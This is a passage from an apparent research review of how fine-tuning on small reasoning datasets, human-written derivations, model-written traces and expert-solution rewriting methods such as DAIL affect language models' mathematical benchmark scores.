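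Both projects reported their main results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark. The first version of LIMO scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH500, up from 16.5% and 79.4% before fine-tuning. The s1 model scored 50.0% and 92.6%, up from 26.7% and 84.0%. Both projects started from the same model, but the AIME scores they reported for it before fine-tuning differ by about ten points. A score of 63.3% on AIME, also quoted for LIMO, belongs to a later version. The project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists a new dataset and model from July 2025.

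Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's AIME score to 56.7% with budget forcing. When the model tries to finish its reasoning, the software replaces the end marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues, sometimes correcting a mistake. A week after releasing s1, they released s1.1, which was trained on the same 1,000 questions with new traces from DeepSeek-R1. Without any added "Wait", s1.1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and it scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for s1. Since the questions were the same, the improvement came from the traces.

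### Whether 1,000 examples beat 59,000

Dohmatob and colleagues compare s1, which was trained on 1,000 examples and scored 56.7% on AIME, with a model trained on all 59,000, which scored 53.3%. Both scores are in the s1 paper, but s1 reached 56.7% only when "Wait" was repeatedly added to its reasoning, and the other model scored 53.3% without it. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave both models the same limit on reasoning length and added no "Wait", s1 scored 50.0% and the model trained on the full set scored 53.3%.

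The model trained on the small set solved 15 of the 30 problems, and the model trained on the large set solved 16. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 in favour of the large one. On this evidence the two sets are about equally good, but training on the small one took 7 hours of GPU time instead of 394. The remaining 58,000 examples added little that a 30-problem test could detect, though this doesn't show that more data did harm.

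The same paper reports that careful selection made a large difference. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 random examples from the pool scored 36.7%, and one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen only for variety of topic scored 26.7%. The gap between the carefully selected set and the variety-only set is too big to be explained by the choice of test problems. But these scores come from single runs, and the researchers warn that results could change noticeably even with identical settings, because two runs might agree for thousands of tokens, then differ in one and end with different answers.

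*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) retested the released models, averaging eight attempts at each question. LIMO scored 53.8% and s1.1 scored 56.3%, both close to their published results. The original s1 scored 35.8%, about 20 points below its published figure. Sun and colleagues suggest that scores from a single run may be inflated, although differences in sampling settings and the use of "Wait" could explain part of the gap.

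### What larger sets add

Sun and colleagues also ran the most direct test of dataset size. They trained the same Qwen model on sets of 100 to 20,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, all with correct answers, and compared the resulting models with ones that other groups had trained on far more data. They used the performance of existing models to sort the AIME 2024 problems into 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard.

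| Training examples | All 30 problems | 10 medium | 12 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 31.3% | 58.8% | 3.1% |
| 500 | 45.0% | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 93.4% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 59.6% | 92.5% | 38.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.9% | 91.3% | 47.9% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 97.5% | 52.1% |
| 20,000 | 63.8% | 93.8% | 49.0% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 64.2% | 95.0% | 47.9% |
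| 800,000 (DeepSeek's distilled model) | 64.2% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 71.7% | 97.5% | 64.6% |

The two OpenThinker models come from OpenThoughts, an open project that builds large collections of reasoning traces. Its 114,000-example set covers mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

Training on 100 examples made the model worse than no training. On the medium problems, the model had made nearly all of its improvement by 1,000 examples, as one would expect from s1 and LIMO. On the hard problems, it kept improving well past that point, from 28.4% to 52.1% with ten times the data. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 2025 competition.

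Dohmatob and colleagues cite 35.4% for 2,000 examples, but Sun and colleagues' table gives 38.5%. The lower figure agrees with Sun and colleagues' text, which says that doubling the set from 1,000 added 7 points. With eight attempts at each of 12 problems, the discrepancy is 3 attempts out of 96. A more important correction is that four other problems were harder than these 12. On those four extremely hard problems, models trained on sets of every size scored 1% or less, and DeepSeek-R1, which generated the traces, scored only 9.4%.

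Sun and colleagues say that accuracy on the hard problems grows logarithmically and levels off at about 65%. A less regular pattern fits the numbers at least as well. Accuracy climbs quickly up to 5,000 examples, stays around 50% up to 800,000, and is higher only for OpenThinker2, whose data may differ in content as well as amount.

Longer training could also explain the earlier gains. Every run made five passes over its data in batches of 32, so the model trained on 100 examples received about 16 updates, the one trained on 1,000 about 160, and the one trained on 10,000 about 1,600. More passes over the 1,000 examples might have closed part of the gap, as repetition did in the parity experiments. No run tested this, which is an important omission for a developer choosing between more derivations and more computation.

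In LIMO's own comparison with OpenThoughts, by contrast, the smaller dataset did better. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on OpenThoughts' 114,000 examples themselves and got 50.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for LIMO's 817 examples. When Sun and colleagues tested the models that each project had released, OpenThinker scored 64.2% and LIMO 53.8%. Which dataset ranks higher therefore depends on who trained and tested the models. Sun and colleagues' results are somewhat more trustworthy because neither dataset was theirs and each team had trained its own model.

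Models trained on small sets mostly lack reliability. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the models that Sun and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples solved between 80% and 90% of the problems at least once. R1 solved a similar share, 90%, within eight attempts, but its average accuracy was at least 20 points higher. One of the hard problems shows how this happens. When the researchers split it into four parts, LIMO succeeded on them 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. If errors on each part were independent, LIMO would solve the whole problem 19% of the time, and it solved it in one of eight attempts. For s1.1, the prediction was 33% and the result was three out of eight. These samples are tiny, but the results fit the simple account of compounding errors in the previous section.

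### Selecting the problems and the traces

A developer who can afford only 1,000 derivations needs to know how much the choice of problems affects the result. Ye and colleagues compared three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by R1. Fine-tuning on the most difficult set gave a score of 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points higher than the easiest set. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since the difficult problems were from past AIME competitions and the easy ones were not. However, the difficult set also gave the best score on MATH500, so familiarity probably does not explain the whole gain.

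Sun and colleagues found smaller effects. Sets of 1,000 traces from a single field, such as algebra or number theory, gave average scores between 51.0% for calculus and 58.6% for geometry. A set chosen for its similarity to the test problems scored 56.0%, about the same as the 55.7% for a general mixture. A set chosen to be unlike the test problems scored 49.6%, so a poor selection can evidently lower the score by several points, even if a good one gains little over a general mixture. Their conclusion that careful curation of small sets is hardly worthwhile therefore goes a little too far.

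The choice of traces had larger effects. On the medium problems, s1, trained on Gemini's traces, scored 58.8%, while s1.1, trained on R1's traces for the same questions, scored 91.3%. Sun and colleagues found that the shortest traces in their pool worked less well than those of ordinary length. The random selection in the s1 paper used Gemini's traces, which helps explain why their general mixture did so much better.

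Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality grades, from bare lists of steps to well-organised explanations with thorough checking. Human and machine solutions could receive any grade. A model trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME and about 12 points higher on MATH500 than one trained on the worst. A larger dataset didn't make up for unsuitable solutions. When they trained the Qwen model on 100,000 conventional step-by-step solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, its AIME score dropped from 16.5% to 6.5%.

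### The same examples in different starting models

To test how much LIMO's results depend on pretraining, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data contained less high-quality mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, while the newer one scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The older model's scores on both tests were lower than the newer model's scores before fine-tuning.

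This is strong evidence that the 817 examples did not teach the newer model competition mathematics from scratch. The model may already have had general mathematical knowledge, the habit of checking and backtracking, or exposure to very similar problems and solutions, but the experiment doesn't show which. Sun and colleagues chose Qwen partly because earlier research had found that its models already check their work and backtrack, while Meta's Llama models did not. Results with Qwen may therefore overstate what 1,000 examples would do for another model, or for a subject that is rare in pretraining text.

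*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models that could already write long traces on the s1.1 examples, as a baseline for its own method. The examples helped one model and hurt another. With 16 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model improved from 69.0% to 77.3% on AIME 2024 and from 51.7% to 64.8% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller but newer reasoning model, fell from 77.9% to 67.1% on AIME 2024 and from 71.3% to 56.0% on AIME 2025. Its responses also became about 40% shorter on average across five benchmarks, so it may have learned to stop reasoning too early.

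Fan and colleagues' method deliberately uses this kind of effect to stop reasoning models from writing thousands of tokens on easy problems. They had a reasoning model write new traces for the s1 questions, then cut each trace into episodes at phrases such as "let me verify". They gave a related model, which answers without long reasoning, a growing number of episodes until it got the answer right. Each training example kept only the episodes that model had needed, which could be none, some or all.

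Training on 1,000 of these examples shortened responses by 31.5% on average, usually with little loss of accuracy, although Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 12 points on AIME 2025. A 7-billion-parameter model scored between 46.7% and 52.5% on AIME 2024 whether Fan and colleagues used 200 examples or 2,000. It had scored 53.8% before fine-tuning, so none of these amounts improved its accuracy. Adding examples, up to 1,000, mainly shortened its responses, from 16,400 tokens to 9,900, so the paper's subtitle, "Less Data Makes Better Reasoners", is accurate only if "better" means more concise.

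### Form and reasoning learned separately

These results resemble the pattern Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx described in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). According to a later paper's summary, they found that models learn format and style from as few as 100 examples, while their reasoning keeps improving with more data. The number of examples needed to learn a format depends on the format. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model needed about 500 to 1,000 examples to adopt R1's long, self-correcting style, and 100 were too few.

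Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, concluded that when a model learns from long traces, their structure matters more than the content of individual steps. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers reduced accuracy only slightly, but shuffling or deleting steps reduced it a lot. This is consistent with s1, which succeeded even though almost half of its traces were wrong.

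Fan and colleagues report a similar result. Fine-tuning on their full set of 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, and fine-tuning on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3%. They conclude that wrong traces contain useful reasoning, such as attempts to break the problem down and correct mistakes. But removing the wrong traces also removed more than half the data and many of the hardest problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. The scores are also consistent with a single attempt at each of 30 problems, in which case the difference is two problems.

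A strong model's failed attempt usually contains many sound steps that another model can learn from, so the usefulness of such attempts as training data doesn't show that experts can be careless. Deliberately corrupted steps are a harsher test. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted six kinds of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They used software to carry each wrong number through the rest of the solution. They varied the type and position of the error, the share of solutions affected, and whether the final answer was also wrong, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each of 361 versions of the dataset.

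Errors in the training solutions did serious damage when a small model learned to imitate short solutions through SFT alone. Accuracy with two attempts at each problem (pass@2) fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to an average of 13.8% when every solution contained an error, and the worst version brought it close to zero. Attaching a wrong final answer to a correct solution was more harmful than corrupting the steps and keeping the right answer, presumably because the test only checks the final answer.

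Misra and colleagues then trained each model further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. The rewards depended on the correct answers to GSM8K's training problems, so this was RLVR. Almost all of the damage disappeared, and every model ended up within two points of the 60.7% reached by the model first trained on clean solutions. A model's score after SFT was almost useless for predicting its score after reinforcement learning.

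They also replaced the solutions with three-line examples that had the right layout but hardly any reasoning. In one, the answer to 655 + 115 was 26. After SFT on eight such wrong examples, followed by reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%, higher than after SFT on thousands of correct human solutions. With eight examples whose sums were correct, it reached 60.9%, so chance probably strongly affects results from sets this small. With reinforcement learning and no SFT, it reached 35.0%.

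Misra and colleagues interpret this to mean that SFT teaches the form of a response and reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. Their scoring may exaggerate the importance of form, because it accepted only answers written in an exact layout, so a model without SFT could lose marks for answers it had worked out correctly. When they allowed 32 attempts at each problem, the model without SFT solved 80.1%, and the best alternatives were less than ten points ahead. The experiment also covers only one small model and one set of school-level problems. The model could already solve 22% of these in a single attempt, so reinforcement learning had correct attempts to reward from the start. Real derivations might still be worth their price for problems that a model never solves.

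## Experiments comparing human-written derivations with model-written traces

Small sets of demonstrations can work, but that doesn't show who should write them. Two studies from 2025 trained the same models on human-written and model-written solutions to largely the same problems. In most comparisons, the models learned less from the human solutions than from the model-written ones, sometimes even when all the model-written ones ended in a wrong answer. It is less clear why. The reasons matter to anyone considering hiring experts, because some possible causes would be easier to fix than others.

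### Fifty problems and four versions of each solution

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few dozen examples could teach a base model to reason at length. The team, led by NVIDIA researchers, randomly picked 50 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, most of them between AIME and the USA Mathematical Olympiad in difficulty. One was to find every integer solution of *x*² + 2*y*² = *z*². Former math competitors, now students, professors and engineers, volunteered to write the solutions. The team then revised the solutions three times and released all four versions as a public dataset, Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning.

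For version 1, the team asked volunteers for complete solutions that explained their thinking in great detail, and told them not to copy the style of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Version 2 divided each solution into phases with stock headings, from "Let's restate the problem" through "But wait..." to "I think this approach works!" Version 3 added a section on special cases right after the restatement, because trying an easier version of a problem often helps human students.

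Version 4 rearranged the steps in the human solutions to follow the order in which someone might discover them. The team had noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, and so tend to state a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model's trace gives results in the order the model reaches them, for example, angle A equals angle B, then B equals C, so the triangle is equilateral.

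For comparison, they had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, attempt each problem 512 times. For each problem, they kept one trace that had the right answer and was roughly as long as the human solutions. They then fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each dataset and tested it on 256 problems from AIME and HMMT, another American competition. The baseline was Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice as large that doesn't write long traces. In the table, pass@1 is average accuracy over 64 attempts, and maj@64 is accuracy when the most common of the 64 answers is used as the final answer.

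| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw QwQ's traces | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
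| Solutions by an ordinary Qwen model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ traces | 20 | about 3,400 to 3,800 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| None (the 72B baseline) | – | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

None of the team's revisions improved on version 1. The differences between the four versions are small and, with only one training run for each, could be due to chance. The gap between human derivations and QwQ's traces is much too large to be chance. Fine-tuning on 20 traces put the model more than five points above the 72B baseline, while fine-tuning on 50 human derivations left it well below.

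Majority voting narrows the gap with the baseline. After training on version 1, the model got 39 of the 256 problems right by majority vote, and the baseline got about 41. But only 5.5% of the model's individual attempts were right, compared with 11.7% of the baseline's. A correct answer can win the vote with a small share of the attempts if the wrong answers are scattered, so the model could apparently find many of the correct answers, but not reliably.

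It's unclear whether the human derivations did any harm. The closest thing to a baseline is the 5.4% that the model scored before fine-tuning, when its prompt included QwQ's 20 traces. It scored about the same after training on human derivations, so they may have had little effect.

QwQ's traces helped smaller models less. After training on them, Qwen2.5-7B scored below the 72B baseline and Qwen2.5-14B only slightly above it. Du and colleagues call this a failure because they define "reasoning mode" as clearly outperforming a much larger model that doesn't reason at length. A 7-billion-parameter model could improve and still miss that demanding standard. The result still fits the selection account, which holds that a larger base model has more skill for a few examples to bring out.

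### Which features of the traces mattered

Du and colleagues varied the QwQ traces to find out what made them effective, using 50 training examples each time. Traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2% pass@1, compared with 19.3% for traces with correct answers, and the maj@64 scores were identical. Removing the ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait", gave 18.7%. Easy, medium and hard problems all gave between 19.4% and 21.2%. Ten problems with five traces each worked as well as 50 problems with one trace each.

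Length had a somewhat larger effect. As the average trace grew from about 2,400 tokens to 7,900, maj@64 rose from 27.0% to 37.1%, while pass@1 stayed between 19.7% and 23.3%. But length doesn't explain why the human derivations did badly, because the shortest set of traces was shorter than all four human versions and still gave a pass@1 of 19.7%.

Version 2, which added "But wait..." and similar headings to human solutions, was unlikely to help, because QwQ's traces worked almost equally well without such phrases. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the paper that shuffled and deleted steps in long traces, found something similar when it inserted extra steps. The resulting models wrote longer responses with more of these phrases, but their accuracy fell to the level of the untrained model or lower. Phrases like "but wait" are useful when the text after them reconsiders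 something, which inserting the phrase alone doesn't accomplish.

Du and colleagues had the same problem with an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They prompted it to think aloud, question its work and correct its mistakes, then to add self-checks to its finished solutions. One prompt had it insert mistakes from a failed attempt and then correct them. Training on thousands of these solutions produced scores between 11.1% and 12.4%, about the same as the baseline.

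### Training settings chosen for the model's traces

The comparison favours QwQ because Du and colleagues tuned their training settings using only the 50 QwQ traces, chose the settings that scored best on the 256 test problems, and then used them for every dataset. When they made the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, ten times larger, the score with QwQ's traces fell from 19.3% to 6.5%, and when they made it ten times smaller, the score fell to 8.5%. Both results are close to those for human derivations.

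Human derivations might therefore have done better with training settings chosen for them. Each run lasted 50 steps, with all 50 examples in every batch, so the model went through each derivation 50 times. With QwQ's traces, 200 steps gave a lower pass@1 than 50. The best number of steps for human derivations could be lower or higher than 50, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The study also used only 50 problems and, for the comparison with human writing, a single base model. That model belongs to the same family as QwQ, which may have made QwQ's traces unusually easy for it to learn. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

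### A broader comparison with shorter solutions

Chandra and colleagues used more examples, several smaller models and solutions of ordinary length. Their human solutions came with MATH, GSM8K and MBPP (about 1,000 short Python problems). For the model-written solutions, they mostly used Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT and sampled 64 attempts at each problem. They put attempts with correct final answers into one dataset and those with wrong answers into another. For code, a wrong solution was one that ran but failed at least one test.

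The MATH datasets contained 7,500 human solutions, 5,809 correct model solutions and 6,076 incorrect ones. The researchers used 594 examples of each kind for GSM8K and 354 for code. They also had Gemma paraphrase some of the human solutions without changing the logic. The table shows the best test accuracy each model reached during training.

| Test and trained model | Human | Model, right answers | Model, wrong answers | Human, paraphrased |
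|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% | – |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 52% | 53% | – |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% | – |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 70% | 69% | – |
| Code, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
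| Code, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

Human solutions came last in eight of the ten rows. Both exceptions are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics. The model solved 53% of MATH500 and 69% of GSM8K before any fine-tuning, and Chandra and colleagues think it had little left to gain from such problems. On MATH500 it did slightly better with human solutions than with Gemma's.

Reporting each model's best score on the test set inflates the results for every dataset and can change their ranking. Llama's best MATH500 score with wrong-answer solutions was 23%, but its average during training was 15%, below the 17% average with human solutions. The result for Gemma-2-2B is more robust. Across five random seeds, it averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer solutions and 22.3% with right-answer ones, and the scores varied by less than a point between runs. Human solutions also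 came last under all six combinations of learning rate and batch size tested. Du and colleagues' study lacks this kind of check.

The comparison with prompting shows most clearly how little the human solutions added. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH500 with four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the same as after training on 7,500 human solutions. Llama scored 19% on MATH500 and 39% on GSM8K either way. In these cases, the human solutions seem to have brought out an ability that four examples in a prompt could also bring out.

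### Useful steps behind a wrong answer

Solutions with wrong answers can be useful training data because a final answer is a poor measure of the steps before it. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. There are 9 ways to do this. One of Gemma's solutions counted the three programmes that include both mathematics courses, then counted the same three twice more, and got 9 by luck. Another correctly separated the cases with both mathematics courses, only algebra and only geometry, but counted 6 programmes instead of 3 in each of the last two cases and got 15.

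A filter that checks only final answers would keep a solution that reached the right answer by luck and discard one that used a better method but got the wrong answer. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. The samples are tiny, but they show how a dataset of wrong answers can consist largely of sound steps.

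Errors still lower accuracy when they affect the whole solution. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas, such as one that multiplied a ratio of lemons to lemonade by the square root of the number of lemons. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these and correct model-written solutions. With a quarter of the solutions flawed, the model scored 18% on MATH500, slightly above the 17% it scored after training on human-written solutions. The score fell to 14% with half of them flawed, 12% with three quarters and 8% with all of them. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 12%.

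Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The three models tested scored between 34% and 38% when trained on solutions with right answers, but only between 16% and 21% when trained on solutions with wrong answers. Every model scored 0% without examples or fine-tuning, so the models clearly learned something from the wrong-answer solutions, but mistakes matter more in a game that depends on an exact sequence of operations. The dataset has no human solutions for comparison.

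The wrong-answer solutions that worked came from fairly capable models. Gemma-2-2B scored 15% when trained on its own wrong-answer solutions, lower than when trained on the human-written ones.

### Inconsistent style

Du and colleagues suggest that their human derivations did badly partly because several people wrote them in different ways. With only 50 examples, it may have been hard for the model to learn what they had in common. Model-written solutions are much more uniform. The idea has some theoretical support, since a mixture of sources can be harder to learn from than a single consistent one.

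Du and colleagues' best evidence is the effect of editing. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edited version 4, the score rose from 4.5% to 7.8%, and to 10.0% when the prompt included QwQ's traces as examples. They think the editing made the structure more consistent. But the editing also replaced people's wording with a model's and removed repetition, and with QwQ's examples in the prompt, it cut the average length by more than half. Any of these changes could have raised the score.

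Version 2 is weak evidence against inconsistency as the explanation, because it gave every solution the same headings and didn't help. But shared headings can't make several writers reason alike. A proper test would compare 50 derivations by one expert with 50 by many, which Du and colleagues didn't do. If inconsistency is the main problem, it would be among the cheaper ones to fix, since a developer could hire fewer writers or give them a stricter guide.

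### Distance from the model's own writing

Chandra and colleagues favour a different explanation, that human solutions are too far from what the model would write itself. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B gave human MATH solutions a lower probability than correct solutions from Gemma-2-27B, so the human ones were less in-distribution. Its average loss per token was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on Gemma-2-27B's, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%. More of the training on human text may therefore go into learning how people phrase things.

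*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) tested the effect of familiarity using only model-written text. Its researchers had strong models paraphrase their own answers without changing the meaning, then grouped the versions by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model being trained. On algebra problems, a Mistral model scored 30% after training on GPT-4's more familiar versions and 23% after training on the less familiar ones. This is good evidence that wording matters by itself, because a model wrote both sets.

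Fan and colleagues found that a model learned better from its own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 was stronger. *Weasel* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, reports that training reasoning models on expert traces from a different model or annotation process could make them worse. Both results fit the view that models learn less well from unfamiliar text, whether a human or another model wrote it.

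The paraphrasing experiment is the most direct test on human solutions, and the gains in the table are large. Paraphrases of human solutions raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 30% to 37%, its highest with any dataset. They also brought Qwen2.5-1.5B close to the score it reached with model-written code. The paraphrases were supposed to keep the same logic, so the human solutions must have contained useful material that the models had failed to learn from the original wording.

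Familiarity may not account for the whole gain. Paraphrasing lowered the perplexity of the MATH solutions by only about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems a small change to produce a seven-point rise. The models may also have learned the expected answer format. In the paper's example, the paraphrase ends with "Final Answer: The final answer is", the wording specified in the test prompt, and the human original doesn't. Format can't explain the gains on code, where the prompt requires only a program.

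Text that is familiar to a model can still be useless for training it. The solutions full of invented formulas had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as correct model-written solutions, but training on them led to a score of 8%, compared with 23% for the correct ones. Familiar wording probably makes good steps easier to learn without making bad steps more useful.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that human derivations lack something besides familiar wording. Solutions by an ordinary Qwen model gave about 12%, compared with about 5% for human derivations. Familiar wording could explain much of that difference, although there were also far more of the Qwen solutions. It can't easily explain why 50 QwQ traces gave 19%, because the ordinary solutions also came from a Qwen model, and thousands of them gave a lower score than just 20 of QwQ's traces. QwQ's traces contained a long attempt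 to find the solution, which the others lacked.

### Solutions written after the search is over

A polished derivation can be correct and still do little to help a model decide what to try next, because the writer has left out the failed attempts. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the explanations in a set of medical questions. The people who wrote them already knew the correct answers, so the explanations often lack the uncertainty and the weighing of alternatives that real diagnosis involves.

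Version 4 was meant to fix this by putting the steps of a finished solution in a plausible order of discovery, and it failed. Such a reconstruction may leave out parts of the actual discovery, because the writer may have forgotten the dead ends or never noticed the reason for choosing one approach over another. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a real record of the discovery would work.

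*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* supports the explanation more firmly. It tested training on model-written traces with all the intermediate reasoning deleted, leaving only the final write-ups, which still explained the solutions at length, step by step. Training on these write-ups wasn't enough to produce strong reasoning. Unfamiliar human style can't have been the problem, because a model had written them.

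To record the search for a solution, Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, had a solver talk through AIME problems while working on them. Speech-to-text software transcribed the speech, including guesses and changes of mind. In a sample about a frog jumping between lily pads, the solver misreads the number of pads, notices the mistake, thinks of a Markov chain and wonders whether there's an easier way. Language models then expanded the transcripts with more checks and reflection. Where the solver had gone wrong, the models kept the mistake and added a correction based on the official solution. A person then edited the text because the models' reflections tended to be superficial.

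Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on 100 of these solutions raised its score from 6.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning it on up to 1,000 official AIME solutions left its score between 4% and 6%. Simonds and Lau averaged their results over three attempts at each of 30 problems, so the first result is a rise from 6 correct attempts out of 90 to 17. The test is small, but the difference is large. Both datasets came from people, so this is the best evidence that the kind of derivation matters as well as who writes it.

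*REL* also comes closest to a success for human derivations, though only a partial one. GPT-4o mini, the model being trained, was one of the models that expanded the transcripts, so much of the final text was probably familiar to it. Another was o1-mini, a reasoning model, and training on its text may have transferred some of its ability. The paper's first author was the annotator, so the style was presumably consistent. Because *REL* addressed all three suspected problems together, its results don't establish which mattered most.

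Simonds and Lau also did not compare their solutions with traces from a strong reasoning model. OpenAI hid o1-mini's reasoning, and Simonds and Lau found that ordinary models couldn't imitate a real search however they worded the prompt. Human recordings provided examples of search that were hard to get at the time. For competition mathematics, openly available traces from models such as QwQ and R1 have since largely met that need. When the recordings included algebra slips, the trained model began to make errors in calculations it had previously done correctly, so Simonds and Lau removed the slips.

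### OpenAI's reasons for using reinforcement learning

OpenAI faced the same shortage of recorded thinking when it developed o1, its first reasoning model. In an October 2024 talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo said that such text is hard to find because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". OpenAI therefore had the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said that the model picked up useful habits during this training, such as correcting mistakes and switching strategy when an approach looked unpromising. The written announcement of o1, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, also credits large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its reasoning productively.

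Parascandolo said that human-written derivations are rare. He did not say that OpenAI had commissioned any and found that they worked less well, though people often treat o1 as proof that they are inferior. It isn't public whether OpenAI used any. *ChatGPT o1*, a commentator's video analysis, reports that OpenAI said it did not train the model on human-annotated reasoning. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* guessed that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write complex reasoning paths as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Both could be partly right if human examples were used early on and model-written ones replaced them later.

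There doesn't seem to be a 2026 experiment in which human derivations beat traces from a strong reasoning model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, describes human-written datasets as reliable but expensive to build and enlarge. It identifies distillation and self-improvement as the sources of large-scale reasoning data.

The existing comparisons cover only mathematics and short programs, and mostly problems that a model could already solve. QwQ found a correct answer to all 50 of Du and colleagues' problems within 512 attempts, so each human derivation could be compared with a model-written trace. Neither study tested problems that models never solve, where experts may be most useful.

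## Experiments that rewrite expert solutions before training on them

Chandra and colleagues found that human solutions usually became better training data after a model paraphrased them. But a paraphrase keeps any gaps in the original, so some newer methods also have the model fill in what the expert left out. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes one such method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), designed for problems that a model can't solve by itself. On these problems, RLVR has no correct attempts to reinforce, and training directly on human derivations tends to work badly, as it did in NVIDIA's study.

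### How the model rewrites a solution

DAIL uses several copies of one model. One copy, the student, receives only the problem. Another, the frozen "informed copy", also receives the expert's solution. It is prompted to reason as if solving the problem for the first time, to derive every intermediate result and never to mention the solution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces, Mendes and colleagues could simply sample the new text from the informed copy. The rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

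This worked less well with reasoning models. They kept citing the expert's solution, and they corrected themselves less often because they already knew where the argument was going. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar effect: the more a model's prompt reveals about the answer, the shorter and more confident its reasoning becomes. For reasoning models, Mendes and colleagues therefore used mixed rollouts, in which the two copies write the text together:

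1. The student proposes the next token.
2. The informed copy calculates how probable that token is, given the expert's solution.
3. If the probability is at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise, the informed copy samples a token of its own.
4. The student continues from there.

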